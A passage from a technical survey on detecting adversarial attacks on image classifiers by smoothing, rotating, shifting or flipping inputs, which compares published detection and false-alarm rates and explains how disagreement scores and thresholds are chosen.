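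There is little direct evidence. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a detector for three vision transformers on ImageNet and said they compared it with feature squeezing, but their results table has no figures for feature squeezing. PGD changed the label on 94.6% of images for one standard transformer, while the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 50 steps and no confidence margin, changed only 33.1%. A high detection rate for Carlini-Wagner would therefore be less useful here, at least when the attacker runs it for so few steps.

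*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative test. It compares its own detector with several older ones, including a 2x2 median filter with the L1 score. The test allowed the filter a false positive rate of 20% on the training images, four times the limit in the 2018 study. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a convolutional network from 2016, the filter distinguished clean from adversarial images with an accuracy of 86.0% for Carlini-Wagner, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM, where guessing would give 50%. The three attacks ranked in the same order in the 2018 study.

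For the vision transformer, they give no Carlini-Wagner result. With PGD the filter did about as well as on the ResNet:

| Classifier and dataset | Detection rate for PGD | Share of alarms that were correct | False positive rate these two figures imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 71% | 29% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 73% | 29% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 82% | 65% | 44% |

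The last column follows from the other two if the test set has equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, which the paper's accuracy figures support. The detection rates are higher than the 55.0% and 42.2% for BIM in 2018, but the filter also raised many more false alarms, so the higher rates don't show that smoothing works better on newer networks.

The implied false positive rates are also hard to reconcile. The same calculation gives 6% for one attack on the transformer and 76% for another on the ResNet. Using one threshold and one set of clean images would give a single rate for each network, so the threshold or the clean images must have differed between attacks. The figures are therefore a rough guide at best. Kaul and colleagues also had no reason to take special care in tuning a competitor's method.

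Their wider set of attacks includes some that resemble the uniform shift in the four-pixel example, such as blurring the image or rotating it by 8 degrees. The filter scored 51.7% against blurring and 52.7% against rotation, hardly better than guessing. An already blurred image changes little when smoothed again. However, both attacks apply a fixed change and don't search for one that works, so some of these images may never have fooled the classifier, leaving the filter no wrong label to undo.

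The square attack, which adds random coloured squares and needs only the classifier's outputs, was the easiest to detect, at 88.5%. It used the same perturbation budgets as PGD. In its usual form, it stops as soon as the label changes, so this result also fits the idea that how far an attack pushes an image past the decision boundary matters more than the size of the perturbation.

### Blur and accuracy on clean images in recent work

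Several papers from 2026 measure how blur alone affects a classifier, without any attack or detector. Their results differ widely, mainly because the networks were trained on different amounts of blur.

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), convolutional networks trained only on sharp images were about 20% accurate on images with a Gaussian blur of $\sigma = 2$. When 10 to 20% of the training images were blurred, accuracy at this blur level rose above 80%, and it reached about 90% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$.

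Large models that take both images and text seem far less sensitive to blurring. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests with the same nominal blur, $\sigma = 2$, on small sets of 100 images. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was 97% accurate before and after blurring, and a version with its weights stored at lower precision lost 3 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the models' robustness, because the experimenters selected images that a model had answered correctly when they were sharp. They concede that this may favour visually simple pictures. The same $\sigma$ also doesn't affect all images equally, since it is measured in pixels and two pixels are a much larger part of a small picture than of a large one.

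Training on blurred images also helps vision transformers classify them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a standard transformer, each on 10,000 ImageNet images blurred at a different strength. All three improved on new blurred images, and the version trained on the strongest blur improved most.

A defender could reduce false alarms by training the classifier on blurred images, so that its prediction changes less often when the detector smooths a clean image. But transformation detectors were meant to avoid retraining the classifier, and the retrained classifier may be less accurate on sharp images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, accuracy on the clean test set fell as the share of blurred training images grew, and it fell most when the blur was strong.

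The four-pixel classifier shows how that loss can happen. Suppose retraining changes its weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so that it uses only brightness and ignores contrast. The fine-grained attack no longer works, because (0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7) now has a weighted sum of 1.2 and keeps the label A. The striped clean image no longer causes a false alarm, because its weighted sum is 0.9 both before and after smoothing. But that sum gives it the label B, and the correct label is A.

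## Detecting attacks by rotating or shifting the image

Unlike smoothing, which changes pixel values in place, a rotation or shift moves the pixels and mostly keeps their values. Classifiers are more sensitive to such movements than people are, and this sensitivity causes both the detections and the false alarms. Turning a clean photograph by a few degrees can therefore cause a false alarm, even though the photograph looks the same to a person and keeps the fine texture, such as fur and whiskers, that smoothing blurs.

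### What a rotation does to the pixels

Let $u$ and $v$ be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distance from the centre of the image. A turn by the angle $\theta$ moves the pixel to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating an image by an angle $\theta$ moves a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$ pixels. The table gives this movement for the middle of an edge, and the corners move 1.4 times as far.

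| Angle | Movement in a 224-pixel image | Movement in a 32-pixel image | Share of the frame left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 1.0 pixels | 0.1 pixels | 0.4% |
| 10° | 19.5 pixels | 2.8 pixels | 7.3% |
| 20° | 38.9 pixels | 5.6 pixels | 12.3% |
| 30° | 58.0 pixels | 8.3 pixels | 15.5% |

To fill each pixel of the rotated image, software finds the corresponding point in the original, which usually lies between four pixels, and takes a weighted average of the four. This method is called bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction $a$ of the way across and $b$ of the way down, the weights are $(1-a)(1-b)$ for the top-left pixel, $a(1-b)$ for the top-right, $(1-a)b$ for the bottom-left and $ab$ for the bottom-right.

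Bilinear interpolation mildly smooths the image because each new pixel is a weighted average of four neighbouring pixels. If the attacker's changes to those pixels are unrelated and average zero, the share of their squared size that remains at one point is the sum of the squared weights, $((1-a)^2+a^2)((1-b)^2+b^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the point's horizontal and vertical offsets from the pixel grid. Each factor averages 2/3 over all positions, so the perturbation keeps 4/9 of its squared size after rotation, or about two thirds of its $L_2$ length. Quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, so they don't reduce the perturbation.

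Rotating a square image also pushes its corners outside the frame, where the software cuts them off, and leaves empty triangles along the border. Most software fills these triangles with black, which adds straight, high-contrast edges that weren't in the original photograph. The fill makes no difference on an MNIST digit because the background is already black.

### Why moving the pixels can undo an attack

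The four-pixel classifier from the previous section also shows the effect of a shift. It has weights (1.5, -0.5, 1.5, -0.5) and assigns the label A to sums above 1.0. The shift moves the first three pixels one place to the right and the last pixel to the front.

| Image | Pixels | Sum and label | Shifted pixels | Sum and label after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, even | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.2, A | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.2, A |
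| The even image under a fine-grained attack | (0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.8, B | (0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5) | 1.6, A |
| Clean, striped | (0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2) | 1.9, A | (0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0.7) | -0.1, B |
| The even image, darkened by 0.15 throughout | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.9, B | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.9, B |

After the shift, each of the attacker's changes is multiplied by the wrong weight, and the attack now raises the sum by 0.4. The shift therefore reverses the perturbation's effect, which smoothing only cancelled. The striped clean image causes a false alarm for the same reason, and the uniformly darkened image again escapes detection.

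A real network slides the same small filters over the whole image instead of tying one weight to each pixel, and the perturbation moves together with the cat it covers, so it is less obvious why a shift should matter. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace the sensitivity to subsampling. As an image passes through a convolutional network, the network repeatedly lowers the resolution, for instance by keeping only every second value in each direction. If a filter responds only when an eye sits exactly at its centre, and the network keeps only the even positions, the response is kept when the eye is on an even pixel and discarded when it is on an odd one. In one large network, InceptionResNetV2, the successive steps together lower the resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so the output is certain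 to stay the same for only one in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ possible shifts.

A gradient-based attack adjusts each pixel based on how the filters line up with the pixel grid. Shifting the image moves the attack's pattern relative to that grid. Rotating the image moves different parts of the pattern by different amounts and also tilts it, so a filter tuned to horizontal stripes is applied to slanted ones.

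The detector therefore depends on a defect in the classifier. If shifting an image never changed the classifier's output, so that $F(T(x)) = F(x)$ for every image, the disagreement score would be zero for adversarial examples too, and a shift-based detector would never raise an alarm. Azulay and Weiss trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10, using a network without subsampling, and its accuracy was about 80%.

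The detector works only if the classifier is stable on ordinary images and unstable on adversarial ones. Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained on many slightly shifted crops of each picture learn to ignore shifts only for images that resemble the training pictures. An adversarial perturbation adds a pattern that probably appears in no training picture, so this stability may not extend to adversarial images. It may not extend to unusual clean photographs either.

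### How often clean images change their label

Azulay and Weiss moved the crop taken from a photograph by one pixel and compared the classifier's top label before and after. For the networks in their table, the label changed on 5% to 14% of ImageNet images. When they first shrank the photograph and set it in a black frame, which is rare in the training data, the label changed on 11% to 29%.

They then ranked 1,000 photographs by how closely they resembled the nearest training images. Almost no labels changed for the most typical photographs, but nearly 30% changed for the least typical. How typical a photograph is depends a lot on how people usually photograph its subject. For example, nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the dog's face.

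Photographers also hold the camera upright. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) partly blame this for the errors that large recent models make on sideways objects and unusual viewpoints. For some classes, more training would not help, because orientation is part of the meaning. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, and an arrow on a road sign means something else after a quarter turn. This is one reason detectors use small angles.

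In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how rotations and shifts affect accuracy without any pixel-level attack. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image width. The last column counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly at all 31 angles they tried, in steps of 2 degrees.

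| Dataset | Unchanged images | Random shift | Random angle | Right at every angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 98.61% | 95.68% | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 88.54% | 75.36% | 24.71% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 73.24% | 67.90% | 44.98% |

Rotation reduces accuracy more than shifting does on all three datasets. As the last column shows, testing many angles and raising an alarm as soon as one changes the label would cause many false alarms. On CIFAR-10, 92.62% of the images were classified correctly at first and only 24.71% stayed correct throughout, so such a detector would flag at least 67.9% of clean images. On ImageNet it would flag at least 31.0%.

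The rotation angles that fool a classifier do not form one continuous range. An image can keep its label at 12 degrees and lose it at 8, so a defender cannot assume that an image that keeps its label at one angle will also keep it at a smaller one.

The lost corners explain only part of this. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with new networks, trained on images with a black border wide enough that rotation cut nothing off. On CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts together then lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 31.7 without the border. On ImageNet, the drop was larger with the border, at 27.0 points compared with 12.6 without it.

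Accuracy also dropped markedly when the experimenters trained a network on rotated images whose empty corners were filled with black and tested it on images with mirrored filling, or the reverse. A defender should therefore fill the corners the same way they were filled in training.

Training on rotated images makes predictions on clean images more stable, but some methods lower accuracy on upright images. On CIFAR-10, adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised accuracy at random angles from 75.36% to 91.14% and lowered accuracy on upright images by 2.6 points. On ImageNet, the same training lowered accuracy on upright images by 10 points and gained little. A slower method, which tries ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss, raised ImageNet accuracy at random angles to 73.74% with no loss of accuracy on upright images.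 None of these experiments measured whether adversarial examples also become more stable, which would make the detector miss some of them.

### Newer classifiers

Recent classifiers tolerate small shifts better, but not perfectly. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested several on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using shifts like those from a slightly moved camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. A random one-pixel shift changed the predicted label on 5.5% of images for ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and on 2.4% for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large set of unlabelled pictures. With nine-pixel shifts, these figures rose to 8.4% and 4.1%. If an adversary could choose the worst of these nine-pixel shifts, they rose to 30.2% and 15.8%.

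More training data alone does not explain the improvement. Open-CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, was about as unstable as ResNet-50 under a one-pixel shift. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that XCiT, another transformer design, kept the same label after 91.4% of whole-pixel shifts and 89.8% of half-pixel shifts. A version redesigned to avoid the sampling problem did so more than 99% of the time, with nearly the same accuracy. By the argument above, this redesign would reduce a shift-based detector's false alarms, and probably also the number of attacks it detects.

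Shifman and Weiss's remedy would have the same effect. It crops each image by a fixed rule that usually picks the same crop from the shifted copy, so the classifier is usually given the same picture twice.

Rotation remains harder for models to handle than shifting. *What DINO saw* (2026) rotated images by 90 degrees, extracted DINOv2's features, rotated the features back, and used them to label every region of the picture. The overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting the image, with pixels wrapping around from one edge to the opposite one, gave 0.760. Rotating a square image by 90 degrees needs no interpolation and leaves no empty corners, so the drop comes from the orientation alone. The task was not classification, and the angle is larger than most detectors use.

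*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller angles by comparing the features of upright and rotated letters in four current image encoders, including DINOv2. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and became less similar beyond that, most of all in DINOv2. Letters on a plain background are an easy case because the corners stay blank when the image is rotated. For photographs, Qiu and colleagues used only quarter and half turns, because other angles leave blank triangles in the corners that could have distorted the results.

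### Clean images with a small margin

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a simple condition for a label change. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, the gap between the highest and the second-highest logit, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes that the transformation makes to the logits. If the label changes, then

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

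Another class can overtake the top one only if the fall in the top logit plus the rise in the other logit covers the margin between them. The Euclidean length of this change is smallest when each logit moves by half the margin, so the minimum is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The toy cat photograph in the first section has a margin of 4.57 - 0.69 = 3.88, so rotating it can change the label only if its logits move by at least 2.74 in Euclidean length.

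The condition holds for every classifier and every transformation, and it explains why the clean images whose labels change are mostly ones the classifier was already unsure about. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes to each image, including a small rotation, a blur and JPEG compression. Among clean images with similar margins, the size of the logit change separated correct from incorrect labels with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

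Against PGD with a budget of 2 brightness levels out of 255, a score based on the six changes separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.83. The classifier's confidence alone gave 0.37, worse than guessing, because PGD made the classifier more certain of its wrong labels than it usually is of right ones. The test does not show how much of the 0.83 is due to rotation.

### Turning the image by half a degree

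*Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) examined how small a rotation is enough to detect an attack, starting at 0.5 degrees. A rotation that small moves no pixel in a 224-pixel image by much more than one position. The classifier was a 34-layer network for 15 kinds of ships, aircraft and other objects relevant to a navy. It was 93% accurate after training that included transformed images. The attack, FGSM, could change each pixel value by at most 0.01.

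Rotating the images changed the confidence in their original labels by an average of 0.5 percentage points for 1,000 clean images and 32.9 points for their 1,000 adversarial counterparts. For one adversarial image, confidence in "submarine" fell from 73% to 13%, and the label became "carrier ship". But confidence also changed by 55.5 points for one clean image.

Mekala and colleagues obtained the often-quoted detection rate of 79.3%, with 97% of clean images passing, by testing 60 rotation angles from 0.5 to 30 degrees rather than a single one. They flagged an image if the change in confidence exceeded a cutoff at any angle. The cutoff for each angle was the average change on clean images plus 1.5 standard deviations. They tested three other transformations the same way, each at 60 increasing strengths.

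| Transformation | Average change on clean images, first step | Average change on adversarial images, first step | Detection rate, 60 steps | False positive rate, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | 79.3% | 3% |
| Shear (slanting the image) | 1.4 points | 31.9 points | 90.0% | 0% |
| Shrinking | 1.3 points | 31.4 points | 85.3% | 0% |
| Shift | 2.3 points | 37.3 points | 93.7% | 0% |

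Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. At 0.5 degrees, the cutoff works out to 3.7 points, and three quarters of the adversarial images moved by more than 5.7 points. That rotation alone should therefore have caught over 75% of them, leaving little for the other 59 angles to add. Yet Mekala and colleagues report that detection rose almost steadily as they added angles. The false positive rates of zero are also surprising. For each of these three transformations, at least one of the clean images used to set the cutoffs exceeded the first cutoff by a wide margin, and each new image had 60 chances to exceed a cutoff.

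The attack was also weak. Even at a limit of 0.05, five times the limit in the detection test, FGSM lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about half. Mekala and colleagues also do not say that they kept only the images that fooled the classifier. The study gives good evidence that tiny movements disturb FGSM perturbations far more than they disturb clean images, but it gives no evidence about BIM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

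### One transformation at a time on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues give the most useful comparison because they tried many transformations on the same images. They attacked Inception V3, a convolutional network, and tested on 360 clean ImageNet photographs and 120 adversarial examples from each of three attacks. For each transformation, they used a separate training set to choose the threshold that maximized the detection rate multiplied by the share of clean images passed. Their disagreement score was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, unlike the L1 score, has no upper limit.

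| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, -10° | 96% | 74% | 58% | 10% |
| Rotation, 10° | 96% | 78% | 52% | 13% |
| Rotation, -20° | 94% | 78% | 72% | 15% |
| Rotation, -30° | 90% | 83% | 78% | 25% |
| Shift by 1 pixel each way | 100% | 78% | 32% | 9% |
| Shift by 9 pixels each way | 98% | 67% | 41% | 12% |
| Left-right flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
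| Upside-down flip | 93% | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Median filter | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |

Nearly every transformation detects the Carlini-Wagner examples, which stop just past the decision boundary. Even a one-pixel shift detects all 120, and it involves no interpolation, so moving the pixels is enough without smoothing. BIM examples are much harder to detect. Liu and colleagues let BIM change each pixel by up to 0.1, which is about 25 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attack could move images far past the boundary.

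At 10 degrees, rotation is about as good as the median filter. The two directions of rotation differ by 6 points on BIM and 3 points on false alarms, and the filter's results fall within that range. With 120 examples, a measured rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Rotating the image by a larger angle catches more BIM examples but causes more false alarms. Between -10 and -30 degrees, the average score of the BIM examples rose from 1.8 to 4.2, and that of clean images from 0.2 to 0.8. As with the wider median filter, the threshold also had to rise, from 0.59 to 1.02, while the average score of the Carlini-Wagner examples stayed near 3. Moving from -10 to -30 degrees catches 20 more of every 100 BIM examples, but it misses 6 more of every 100 Carlini-Wagner examples and causes 150 more false alarms per 1,000 clean images. Stopping at -20 degrees gives most of the improvement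 on BIM with a third of the extra false alarms.

The two flips show the effect of training on upright pictures clearly, because neither needs interpolation or cuts off any corners. Photographs commonly show dogs facing left or right, but rarely upside down. The average score on clean images was 0.06 for the left-right flip and 1.35 for the upside-down flip, which flagged 43% of clean images even with a high threshold.

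The false positive rates in the table may be too low. In a second table, Liu and colleagues report a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 81% and a recall (the detection rate) of 84% for the rotation by -10 degrees. With 360 adversarial and 360 clean images, a recall of 84% means about 302 correct alarms. If these are 81% of all alarms, there were about 71 false alarms, which is a false positive rate of about 20%, not 10%. The recall also differs from the first table, where the three detection rates average 76%.

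The difference between the two tables is larger for the one-pixel shift. Its precision of 70% and recall of 91% in the second table imply 39% false alarms, compared with 9% in the first. Lower thresholds in the second table would explain why both the detection and false alarm rates are higher there, but Liu and colleagues don't mention changing the thresholds. Until someone repeats the measurement, it is safer to expect 10 to 20% false alarms from a 10-degree turn on this network.

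### Forty-five copies and a trained detector

Tian and colleagues detected attacks at much higher rates by making many transformed copies of each image and using a small neural network to evaluate them.

1. Shift the image by 0, 1 or 2 pixels up, down, left or right. This gives nine versions, including the unshifted one.
2. Turn each version by five angles: -30, -15, 0, 15 and 30 degrees for MNIST, or -50, -25, 0, 25 and 50 degrees for CIFAR-10. This makes 45 copies, one of which is the original image.
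3. Run the classifier on every copy and keep the ten logits each time.
4. Join them into one list of 450 numbers and pass it to the small network, which has learned from examples to answer "clean" or "adversarial". It has one hidden layer of 128 units for MNIST and a second one of 32 units for CIFAR-10.

The method uses a trained detector instead of a disagreement score or a fixed rule that the predictions must agree. This matters on CIFAR-10, where rotating by 50 degrees probably changes the predicted label of many clean images. Engstrom and colleagues' classifier, a different network, already lost 17 points of accuracy at random angles of up to 30 degrees. A trained detector can learn which changes in the predictions are normal for a rotated cat and ignore them.

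Tian and colleagues made the adversarial examples with the $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner, using random target labels. They report that the detector caught nearly 99% of the examples from uninformed attackers. They plot the detector's accuracy on clean images but don't give a numerical false positive rate. They also removed the images that the classifier mislabelled, which makes the clean set easier.

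They also varied the attack's confidence margin $\kappa$. In a preliminary test with rotation alone, examples with $\kappa = 0$ lost their wrong label at smaller angles than those with larger margins, as the inequality of Kalita and Singh would suggest. But a larger margin also makes the perturbation more visible. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 50 increased its average $L_2$ size from 1.94 to 7.72.

Tian and colleagues trained separate detectors on examples with $\kappa = 0$, 20 and 40, and a fourth on all three. The fourth did best. Detectors trained at a moderate margin also recognised examples with higher margins, but the one trained only at $\kappa = 0$ did not. A likely reason is that an attack with no margin leaves the top two logits of the untransformed adversarial image almost equal. A detector can learn to look for this near-tie, which disappears when the attacker uses a larger margin.

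### Why the two studies disagree about iterative attacks

Tian and colleagues also tested the detector on attacks it was not trained on. It flagged 99.9% of examples from the iterative fast gradient sign method (also called BIM) at each of three budgets. Liu and colleagues caught only 58% of BIM examples by rotating the images 10 degrees. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, and no experiment has isolated their effects.

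One is the dataset, which Tian and colleagues do not name for this test. It was almost certainly MNIST, because their one-step attack fooled the classifier only 17.5% of the time at a budget of 0.1, far too rarely for colour photographs. A rotated digit image has no visible corners and keeps its thick strokes, and a random rotation lowers an MNIST classifier's accuracy less than half as much as an ImageNet classifier's. Because predictions on clean digits are more stable, a detector can react to smaller disagreements without raising many false alarms.

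The number of copies probably matters too. A BIM example may keep its wrong label after one particular turn, but it is less likely to behave like a clean image in all 45 copies. Raising an alarm at any label change would cause false alarms as well as detections, as Engstrom and colleagues' figures show, so a detector that uses extra copies needs a better way to combine them. Liu and colleagues' results support this, since their detector that learns from nine transformations does better than any single one.

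The trained detector also receives logits, which still vary with the size of a lead after the probabilities have levelled off. If rotating the image cuts the wrong label's lead from 30 logits to 10, a score based on probabilities barely changes, but the drop is clear in the logits. The detector also doesn't have to rely on the transformations, because one of its 45 copies is the untransformed image. The attack budgets in this test were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and changes of that size may produce logits unlike those of any clean digit. The detector could then recognise the attack without comparing copies.

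## Scoring the disagreement and setting the threshold

Once the classifier has labelled the image and its transformed copy, the detector needs a rule for when the two predictions differ too much. It can compare the top labels, measure a distance between the two probability vectors, or pass several distances to a small trained network. The choice of rule changes which clean images cause false alarms, even with the same classifier and transformation.

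### Comparing labels and comparing probabilities

Comparing labels requires no threshold, but it treats every label change alike. If the prediction goes from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55), the label changes although only a tenth of the probability has moved from one class to the other. The L1 score is 0.2, so a detector with an L1 threshold of 1.14 raises no alarm. An L1 detector can also raise an alarm when the label stays the same, as shown in the first section.

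The classifier's confidence limits how often the two rules can disagree. At a threshold of 1.14, an alarm means that more than 0.57 of the probability has moved between classes. Suppose the label stays the same, with confidence $a$ on the image and $b$ on the copy. That class has at least $\min(a, b)$ of the probability on both, so at most $1 - \min(a, b)$ can have moved. An alarm can therefore occur without a label change only if the classifier's confidence is below 0.43 on the image or on the copy.

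Now suppose the label changes, and the classifier gives the old label a probability of $a$ on the image and the new label a probability of $b$ on the copy. The old label can have a probability of at most $1 - b$ on the copy, so it has lost at least $a + b - 1$. The score must exceed 1.14 if $a + b$ is more than 1.57, for instance if both confidences are 80%. The label changes that raise no alarm are those made with low confidence, which are common among clean images because the classifier's confidence in the original label was often low.

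### What accuracy reveals about label changes

A defender can estimate how many false alarms a label comparison would cause without running the detector, by comparing the classifier's accuracy on clean images before and after they are transformed. The share of labels that change is at least as large as the drop in accuracy, because the drop is a net figure, as the section on smoothing explained.

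There is an upper limit too. An image has only one correct label, so whenever the label changes, at least one of the two labels is wrong. The share of label changes cannot exceed the two error rates added together. If $A$ is the accuracy on clean images and $A_T$ the accuracy on their transformed copies, then

$$A - A_T \;\le\; \text{share of label changes} \;\le\; (1 - A) + (1 - A_T)$$

The table applies this to the accuracy figures of Xu and colleagues.

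| Dataset and filter | Lowest possible share of label changes | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2x2 median | 0.15% | 1.29% |
| CIFAR-10, 2x2 median | 5.55% | 15.87% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means 11-3-4 | 3.66% | 13.98% |
| ImageNet, 2x2 median | 4.30% | 64.90% |

With the 2x2 median filter on CIFAR-10, a detector that compares labels would flag at least 5.55% of the clean test images and possibly as many as 15.87%. It cannot keep false alarms at 5%, because it has no threshold the defender could raise to reduce them. For ImageNet, the range is too wide to be useful because the classifier gets 30% of the unfiltered photographs wrong.

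On MNIST, comparing labels would cause very few false alarms but miss many attacks. The median filter raises the share of BIM images with the right label only from 9% to 16%. With the L1 score, the same filter detects 27.7% of the successful BIM examples. Filtering barely changes the predictions on clean MNIST images, so even a tiny change in probability is unusual enough to justify an alarm.

### L1 distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence

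Xu and colleagues chose the L1 distance as a natural measure and left open whether another would work better. Liu and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up logarithms of ratios:

$$D_{KL}(x) = \sum_i F(x)_i \,\ln \frac{F(x)_i}{F(T(x))_i}$$

The sum weights each class by its probability on the original image. It is 0 when the two predictions are identical and grows without limit as the copy's probability for the original label approaches zero.

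When the classifier is certain of its label on the original image, the L1 and KL scores depend only on $q$, the probability it gives that label on the copy. The L1 score is $2(1 - q)$ and the KL score is $-\ln q$. Both rise as $q$ falls, so they rank these images in the same order and flag the same ones if their thresholds correspond to the same $q$. For example, an L1 threshold of 1.14 and a KL threshold of 0.84 both correspond to $q = 0.43$.

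The choice matters when the classifier is unsure of the original image, as the last row of this table shows.

| Prediction on the image | Prediction on the copy | L1 score (alarm above 1.14) | KL score (alarm above 0.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.00 | 1.63 |

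The last row resembles the weak Carlini-Wagner example in the first section, which the L1 score missed. The KL score is high because the wrong label's probability fell by a factor of 50. The KL score would catch this attack, but it would also flag a clean photograph if the classifier gave two labels similar probabilities before the transformation and strongly favored one of them afterward.

The conversion also helps compare the two studies. For the median filter on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues used a KL threshold of 0.319. Assuming natural logarithms, this corresponds to an L1 threshold of about 0.55 for images on which the classifier is certain. Xu and colleagues used an L1 threshold of 1.15 for their 2x2 median filter on ImageNet, about twice as high. The networks differed, but the lower threshold probably explains much of why the KL detector flagged 12% of clean images.

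### Setting the threshold from clean images

Xu and colleagues set the threshold without any adversarial examples, in four steps:

1. Collect clean images of the kind that the system will receive.
2. Transform each one and calculate its disagreement score.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the scores exceed.

The CIFAR-10 threshold was based on about 550 clean images. At most 27 of them could exceed it, so it was set at the 28th highest score. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 28 in 551, or 5.1%. That is an average over many possible sets of 550 images. For any one set, the true false positive rate typically lies between about 4% and 6%.

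Recent detectors of other types set their thresholds the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector that counts suspicious internal features of a model instead of comparing predictions. For a target false alarm rate of 2%, its threshold is the 98th percentile of the scores on clean images. The paper presents this as a guarantee that at most 2% of clean images cause an alarm, but the limit is guaranteed only for the images used to set the threshold. The rate on new images can exceed 2% by chance.

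The threshold also applies only to the classifier and the kind of image for which the defender set it. Averaging predictions over transformed copies of an image is a common way to improve medical image classifiers, and it assumes that the average stays close to the prediction on the original. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) found that this assumption fails systematically on small images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. A transformation detector relies on a similar assumption for each clean image, so a threshold set on ordinary photographs could cause many false alarms in a hospital.

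### The threshold as a measure of damage

When the target false-alarm rate is 5%, the threshold measures how strongly the transformation disturbs the most sensitive 5% of clean images, so it can be used to compare transformations that work in quite different ways.

Besides smoothing, Xu and colleagues tried reducing the colour depth. An ordinary colour image has 256 levels for each of red, green and blue. Reducing it to $i$ bits leaves $2^i$ levels. The software takes each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by $2^i - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. With 3 bits, for example, a value of 0.44 becomes 3/7, or 0.43. With 1 bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, leaving only eight possible colours.

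| Transformation on CIFAR-10 | Threshold for 5% | Probability that must move | Detection rate, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour depth, 1 bit | 1.9997 | 99.99% | 1.3% |
| Colour depth, 3 bits | 1.7822 | 89% | 40.9% |
| Colour depth, 4 bits | 0.7930 | 40% | 44.6% |
| Colour depth, 5 bits | 0.3301 | 17% | 30.9% |
| Median, 2x2 | 1.1296 | 56% | 83.6% |
| Median, 3x3 | 1.9431 | 97% | 48.6% |
| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 0.7537 | 38% | 55.1% |

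With 1-bit colour, about one clean image in twenty scores 1.9997 or more. On these images, the classifier goes from near certainty in one label to near certainty in another, just as it does on a successfully repaired adversarial example. No threshold can separate these clean images from the adversarial ones, so the detector catches almost no adversarial images.

A low threshold doesn't by itself make a good detector. The threshold reflects only how much a transformation disturbs clean images, and a defender has to weigh that against how much it disturbs adversarial ones. Reducing colour to 5 bits hardly disturbs clean images, but it also leaves most attacks intact. The 2x2 median filter disturbs clean images more but detects far more attacks, because it has a much larger effect on adversarial examples.

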